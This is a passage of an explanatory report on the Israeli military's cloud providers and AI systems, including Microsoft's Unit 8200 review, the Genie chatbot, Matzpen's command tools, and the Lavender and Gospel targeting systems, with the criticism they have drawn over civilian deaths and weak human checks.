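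In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence to date that the military had used Azure to harm people in Gaza. The Guardian published the Unit 8200 investigation on 6 August, and nine days later Microsoft opened a formal review led by the law firm Covington & Burling (Microsoft, 2025). On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within the Defense Ministry but would continue to provide cybersecurity services to Israel (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

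By then, Unit 8200 had probably moved its data out. GeekWire, citing The Guardian, reported that the unit had transferred the data in early August and planned to put it on AWS. The withdrawal covered specific subscriptions, and there is no sign that it affected Matzpen or any other Lotem unit.

Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 and said its "factual findings remain the same", according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry*. The company promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts and a review of how it oversees security clearances in some countries. Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review* adds that Microsoft would periodically check whether customers were following its rules, especially in conflict zones, and give employees more ways to raise concerns. In May, the Electronic Frontier Foundation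 (EFF), an American digital-rights group, and four other organisations had asked Microsoft to publish its findings. EFF also criticised the company for not explaining the reported firing of its country manager for Israel.

Employees had been protesting at all three companies. Hundreds of Google and Amazon workers signed an open letter within months of the Nimbus deal, and Google fired 50 people after sit-ins in April 2024. Microsoft fired five in connection with protests by No Azure for Apartheid, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*. The protests have continued since the withdrawal. In July 2026, Ynet reported that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200. It is unclear how much the protests influenced Microsoft. Smith credited The Guardian, whose sources had information the company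 could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. The Nimbus terms would have given Google and Amazon much less freedom to act.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Officials at Israel's Justice and Finance ministries had foreseen that Israel could lose access to cloud services. In 2022, the Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting these services, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. +972 Magazine reports that Unit 8200 went ahead with using Microsoft's cloud regardless. The unit had an ordinary commercial contract and kept much of its data abroad, which made it easier for Microsoft to end the service.

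Renting also has a long-term cost. Commercial capacity is good value in a surge because the army can give it back afterward, but an archive needs more storage as it grows. A source familiar with the Unit 8200 project said that moving the data to Microsoft cost significantly more than buying servers would have. Going back to the army's own servers would require a unit used to keeping everything to start deleting data. Col. Avi Dadon, who headed the Defense Ministry's purchasing administration until 2023, told +972 and Local Call that going back was "almost impossible".

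Microsoft's restrictions are also reportedly complicating the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the October 2023 attack. The defence has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings, according to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*.

Some Israeli officials want local alternatives. Erez Askal, whom The Jerusalem Post calls Israel's AI chief, warned in November 2026 about relying on foreign AI companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Jeen Defense wins 14.9m NIS defense AI contract* reports that the Defense Ministry has ordered an Israeli-made "sovereign" AI platform for 14.9 million shekels, a small sum compared with Nimbus. The military also depends on foreign companies for computers it keeps on its own bases. During the war, Military Intelligence systems supplied by the American company Cisco crashed and had outages lasting hours. Senior defence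 officials threatened to cancel a deal that had earned Cisco about $67 million, until the company sent staff to military sites and fixed the faults, according to Ynet.

### Sirius and the move away from Microsoft

Project Sirius is meant to give the army commercial cloud technology without an outside connection. Dadon described it as a private, air-gapped cloud for only the IDF and the Defense Ministry. Security sources said it would be built on the big providers' infrastructure. A provider could not switch off such a cloud remotely, though the army would presumably still need the provider's updates and spare parts.

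Officials had discussed the idea for more than a decade, and Globes first reported the project in 2021. In May 2024, the military advertised for an expert to move some systems to Nimbus and prepare "core, operational systems" for Sirius. The ministry had not signed a contract by August 2024, and no signing seems to have been reported since.

Reports differ on how far the move to Nimbus has progressed. Kushnir said in 2024 that the Defense Ministry was migrating from Azure to Google and Amazon, and that the war had accelerated the process. But in late October 2025 The Jerusalem Post wrote that the IDF was "far from" basing its operations on Nimbus and still relied largely on Microsoft servers. The Post gave no figures, and Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* carried nearly identical text, so it is not independent confirmation. Kushnir's and the Post's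 accounts could both be true if new projects went to Google and Amazon while older systems stayed on Azure. The transfers to AWS reported in 2026 show that some military data has moved, but there is no public figure for the share that remains with Microsoft.

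## Data and AI tools for commanders and combat forces

Commanders and troops usually used the IDF's clouds through software that ran on them, much of which came from Lotem's units. The C4I directorate's "operational data and AI factory" collects reports, recordings and video in shared stores, where commanders can search them or have AI summarise them. Separate applications handle video, maps and fire. Two better-known AI systems, Lavender and the Gospel, came from Military Intelligence and recommended people and buildings as targets.

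### How the data factory works

Aviad Dagan, now head of the directorate, presented the idea before the war, when he ran the IDF's digital transformation administration. In his example, reported by The Jerusalem Post, sensors detect an enemy. Software then identifies the enemy, checks which Israeli forces are in range and how much fuel their drones have left, and sends an order to the most suitable force.

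During the Gaza war, the factory had separate sections for audio, text, video and images, Grossman told a Tel Aviv University conference covered by The Jerusalem Post. Each kind of data needs different software. A program has to transcribe speech before anyone can search it for a word, and has to recognise vehicles in a video before anyone can search for them. In Lotem, the Text Factory, a small Matzpen team, worked on text, and another team worked on video, images and audio, according to Wullman in *Like ChatGPT, only secret*.

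Suppose a company reports by radio that it is under fire while a drone films the same street. Speech recognition turns the radio report into text, and image recognition labels the drone footage. Both results go into a shared store with their time and place. A brigade commander who asks what has happened on that street since noon can then get one summary of both.

The radio part of this process is fairly new. Rosenne quotes Karadi, the former chief signal officer, as saying that radio talk used to be lost once spoken, but the army now stores it as data. In December 2025, Ynetnews reported that the directorate had developed a tool that transcribes all the IDF's radio networks in real time, so that brigade commanders can query a database instead of asking for a status report. Fabian, covering the same announcement, listed the tool among those still in development, so it was probably not yet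 in general use.

The army calls its shared data stores "lakes". Lt. Col. Mark Mendelman told the journalist Joe Charlaff that an officer in each area of operations creates a lake for that area, and that all commanders can use all the lakes. In practice there must be limits, because Col. Rotem Bashi, Matzpen's commander, told Ynetnews that connections between systems depend on cybersecurity and each network's classification.

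One product of the factory is the Events Repository, which gathers classified reports, updates from rescue teams and social media posts about each event. Bashi was impressed by how well the AI combined this material. "I don't understand how the system connected it all," he said in a Haaretz interview quoted in OODA Loop's *ChatIDF*. But if the head of the unit that builds the software cannot follow its reasoning, a commander in a hurry will find that reasoning hard to check.

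### Genie

The Text Factory built Genie, an internal chatbot that looks much like ChatGPT. By spring 2025, a first version had been running in all the military's command centres for about a month. A commander could ask it, for example, which unit first raided al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, instead of searching several unconnected systems.

The Genie chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When someone types a question, a search program finds relevant passages in the army's documents, and a language model writes an answer based on them, with references. This let the army use an open-source model instead of training its own from scratch. Genie updates whenever someone uploads or edits a document, so new information is available quickly, according to The New Arab's *Israel using AI chatbot 'Genie' to carry out military operations in Gaza*.

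Captain D., who headed the Text Factory, told Wullman that accuracy was the biggest challenge and that Genie answered only from approved sources. This restriction makes invented answers less likely, but the search can still miss an important report, and the model can misread one it finds. Commanders can catch such mistakes by opening the references, if they have time.

In spring 2025, Genie's developers still called it a "trial version" and did not fully trust it for decision-making. They received daily feedback from three command centres and expected to finish the full version in three or four months. Genie used data from the operational cloud, but not from the logistics and medical systems.

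A year later, Ynetnews reported that the army had built Genie into its main command systems during the war with Iran. Genie could now answer questions about orders and missions, summarise classified documents, transcribe conversations and describe what happens in a video. Ynetnews also wrote that Genie "even advises commanders on how to manage combat". This would be a big change from 2025, but the article gives no example and does not attribute the claim to Bashi or anyone else. In Ynetnews' *Shaping the new battlefield*, a senior officer also said that the army was using some AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks independently, in systems the officer did not name.

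The New Arab lists Genie and the Gospel among Israel's "AI-based killing tools", but Captain D. described Genie as a tool for finding information, not for proposing targets. A commander could still use its answers to plan an attack. Genie is also separate from a language model that Unit 8200 was training on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. +972 Magazine revealed that model in *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*.

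### Applications used in the Gaza war

Some of the directorate's wartime software was AI, but several of the most widely used tools seem to have been ordinary software. Officers and journalists often call all of it AI.

| Tool | What it does | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Z-Tube | Shows live and recorded video | None reported |
| MapIt | Puts forces, targets and reports on a shared map | None clearly reported in the Gaza war; sorts incoming reports with AI by 2026 |
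| Hunter | Signals targets and manages fire at them | Detects patterns of behaviour |
| Rocket-cell forecasts | Estimate where launch teams will appear | Yes |
| Golden Hour | Tracks and directs medical evacuations | Presented as AI, but may be ordinary software |
| Identification of the dead | Compares fingerprints and dental records | Matching algorithms; a newer AI system was in development in December 2025 |
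| Reserve call-up | Summons and manages reservists | None reported |

Ma'of launched Z-Tube in 2017 and expanded it greatly during the war, according to Rosenne. It carries video from drones, aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles. A user can draw a shape on a map to see every camera in that area, watch several feeds at once, or rewind. The recordings also let the army review its strikes.

MapIt and Hunter date from the start of the war. Responsible Statecraft describes Hunter as an application for signalling targets that uses AI to detect patterns of behaviour. Rosenne writes in one place that it shows where rockets and drones were launched, and in another that it manages strikes on targets that troops discover in the field. These could all be functions of one program, since a launch site is a target the army wants to hit quickly. An officer who served in a combat operations room told +972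 and Local Call that soldiers used to watch the enemy through binoculars, but now "you're fighting from inside your laptop".

A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, attributed Hunter, Z-Tube and MapIt to intelligence units. The evidence that they came from Lotem is stronger. Col. Eli Birenbaum, then commander of Matzpen, presented Hunter at the July 2024 IT for IDF conference, Rosenne names Ma'of as Z-Tube's developer, and The Jerusalem Post calls MapIt a Matzpen program. Intelligence units may well have supplied data to all three.

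The rocket forecasts combined hundreds of data sources, including past launch sites, Hamas's firing methods and reports from the latest fighting. Ynetnews' *IDF expands use of artificial intelligence in Gaza war against Hamas* reports that the software correctly predicted where launch teams would appear near the border, and that the IDF hit such teams at least twice. The article doesn't give the number of wrong predictions, so the software's accuracy is hard to judge from these successes.

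The Golden Hour software shows all evacuations from the battlefield and helps medical staff choose a hospital based on the type of injury and how busy each hospital is. It is named after the short period in which a badly injured person most needs to reach hospital. Ynetnews links the software to the large number of severely wounded soldiers who survived, but does not separate its effect from that of helicopters, surgeons and treatment in the field.

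Lotem's systems also helped personnel staff manage the reserve call-up, according to Grossman. To help identify the dead, Lotem combined stored records with matching algorithms and gave staff access through the cloud and mobile devices. Israel National News' *Teleprocessing Corps* lists a newer identification platform and a reserve mobilisation system among the directorate's products in late 2025.

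### Lavender and the Gospel

Lavender and the Gospel came from the intelligence side, where Unit 8200 led the work on AI. The Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, searches intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other military sites. An intelligence analyst reviews each target it recommends, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the target bank, a list of places and people that the army may attack.

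The Lavender tool scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number can raise the score. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), officers set the score above which the army can mark someone as a target. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracks phones and alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home.

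Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". With this method, developers train the software on data about people the army already suspects, and it searches the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. The developers have no confirmed list of civilians for comparison, so it is hard to measure how often the software is wrong. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of a million people with no link to an armed group, it would list 10,000 of them.

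Lotem's applications helped troops share information about targets and attack them, while Lavender and the Gospel proposed new targets. This difference may explain why Ynetnews wrote early in the war that it was too soon for AI to recommend priority targets. Ynetnews was describing the C4I directorate's tools, but the army was already using the Gospel to recommend targets.

### Where the systems meet

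However, the two groups of systems shared data. A security source told +972 and Local Call that targets were "the heaviest layer" on MapIt, and that it looked as if every house had one. The source did not say how many had come from the Gospel or Lavender. According to The Washington Post, MapIt also estimated in real time how many civilians a strike might harm in an area the army had told people to leave.

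Such estimates can be dangerously wrong. Human Rights Watch examined an evacuation monitor that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and tracked residents by their mobile phones. Phone masts give only an approximate location, and many people could not charge their phones after Israel cut Gaza's power supply. An area could therefore look emptier than it was. It is unclear whether MapIt used this monitor.

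Matzpen's Loham system (also written LOCHEM) is even closer to the decision to strike. It links the target bank to the available aircraft, munitions, fuel and ground forces so that planners can organise large waves of attacks. Bashi told The Jerusalem Post that Matzpen's applications "helped decide priorities" during the war with Iran, though Loham does not determine whether a person or building is a lawful target. A mistake in the target bank can pass through Loham into a pilot's mission unless someone notices it.

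Matzpen has also connected Maestro, its main command system, to Panorama, which shows what Military Intelligence is collecting. Bob adds in *Inside the IDF unit that extended big data to the Iran war* that Matzpen works with the Mossad and the Shin Bet, Israel's foreign and domestic intelligence services, to adapt applications for operations.

### The Iran and Lebanon campaigns of 2026

By the time Roaring Lion began on 28 February 2026, several separate tools had become part of a connected system. Maestro shows the air force, the intelligence branch, the regional commands and the General Staff the same picture of the battle. Gantt-IT manages timetables and warns planners of conflicts, such as an airstrike that would hit a place while Israeli troops are there, or two units about to attack the same target. Staff used to sort these out by phone.

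The air force first used Loham in operations in June 2025, after years of development, and relied on it to plan strikes in 2026. Bashi said that gathering data for some operational decisions used to take days and now takes hours or even minutes. According to CTech's *From drones to warnings*, a senior officer told reporters that the army would have struggled to manage so many attacks without AI, which did planning work that once needed large teams.

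Matzpen also helped warn troops in late March, when a Hezbollah fighter fired an anti-tank missile at Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon. Bashi said an alert reached them within two seconds. An anti-tank missile can take around ten seconds to fly three kilometres, so an alert that fast could leave time to take cover. Bashi told Ynetnews that the alert had saved several soldiers, and told The Jerusalem Post that nobody was hurt. This is one successful case, and he did not say how often the system misses a missile or raises a false alarm.

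The army wanted to warn fewer civilians who were not in danger, sparing them unnecessary trips to shelters. Early in the war, the first warning of a possible Iranian missile strike covered an area with two million people. Matzpen, Military Intelligence, the air force and the Home Front Command used AI to improve the forecasts, and the number fell to 900,000 and sometimes lower. The Jerusalem Post does not report how many missiles landed outside the smaller areas, so its account does not show whether the change was safe.

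Lotem's former units share the credit for the warnings with the air force's Ofek unit. Ynetnews' *The first AI war* reports that Ofek runs the systems that track missiles and underpin the civilian alerts.

Friendly fire continued despite better data. Bashi said soldiers usually knew where other Israeli units were, but some were pinned down so badly that they had no time to look at the information.

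### Speed, mistakes and civilian deaths

Most of the serious criticism concerns the intelligence systems. Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel produced 100 a day. On 2 November 2023, the IDF announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, an average of more than 400 a day since the war began. In 2026, Ynetnews reported more than 15,000 targets in 15 days, or about 1,000 a day. The pace had not slowed, although the army may count targets differently in the two wars.

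Two people told The Washington Post that at the start of the Gaza war, the army went from requiring two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction by Lavender to requiring only one. An intelligence officer said that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming Lavender's prediction. Checking a recommendation could take from three minutes to five hours. +972 and Local Call reported that the army later decided Lavender was not reliable enough and used it less.

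By December 2024, Gaza's health authorities had counted 45,000 deaths, more than half of them women and children. The IDF disputes their data. Commanders also accepted more civilian deaths per strike than before, so software alone cannot explain the toll. The Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, put the limit at about 15 civilians for one low-ranking Hamas member. Automation probably made this policy deadlier by giving the army many more low-ranking people to attack. No public evidence shows how many deaths AI errors caused.

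*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reports that an Israeli intelligence officer said he had seen targeting errors caused by wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The Washington Post also reported that an internal audit found that Arabic-language systems failed to interpret important slang. There is a similar risk when the data factory transcribes Israeli radio traffic, because a wrongly transcribed unit name or street could put troops in the wrong place on the map.

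Some former commanders think the army trusted its technology too much. Two of them told The Washington Post that Unit 8200's focus on AI was a significant reason the Hamas attack surprised Israel, because it became harder for analysts to bring warnings to senior officers. Reports to those officers also did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. Genie's references should make the source easier to see, at least for commanders who use them.

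The IDF replies that AI does not decide to open fire and that analysts and senior officers examine each target. It says its tools improve accuracy and have often reduced civilian casualties. "They make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy," it told Mednick and colleagues. The legal commentary *Israel – Hamas 2024 Symposium – Beyond The Headlines* (2024) also argues that people who speak of a "mass assassination" factory misunderstand both how armies work and what AI can do.

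The army's reply addresses the charge that machines choose whom to kill on their own, but it does not settle whether the officers checked carefully enough. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation after three minutes, with little other evidence, makes the final decision but may add very little judgment of their own.

No outside body appears to have tested any of these systems and published the results. The performance figures for Matzpen's tools come from the officers who develop or command them. Human Rights Watch produced the closest thing to an independent assessment, using official statements, press reports, interviews and military data that the IDF had apparently put online by mistake. It had no access to the software. It assessed the evacuation monitor, Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?", but not Genie, Maestro or Loham.
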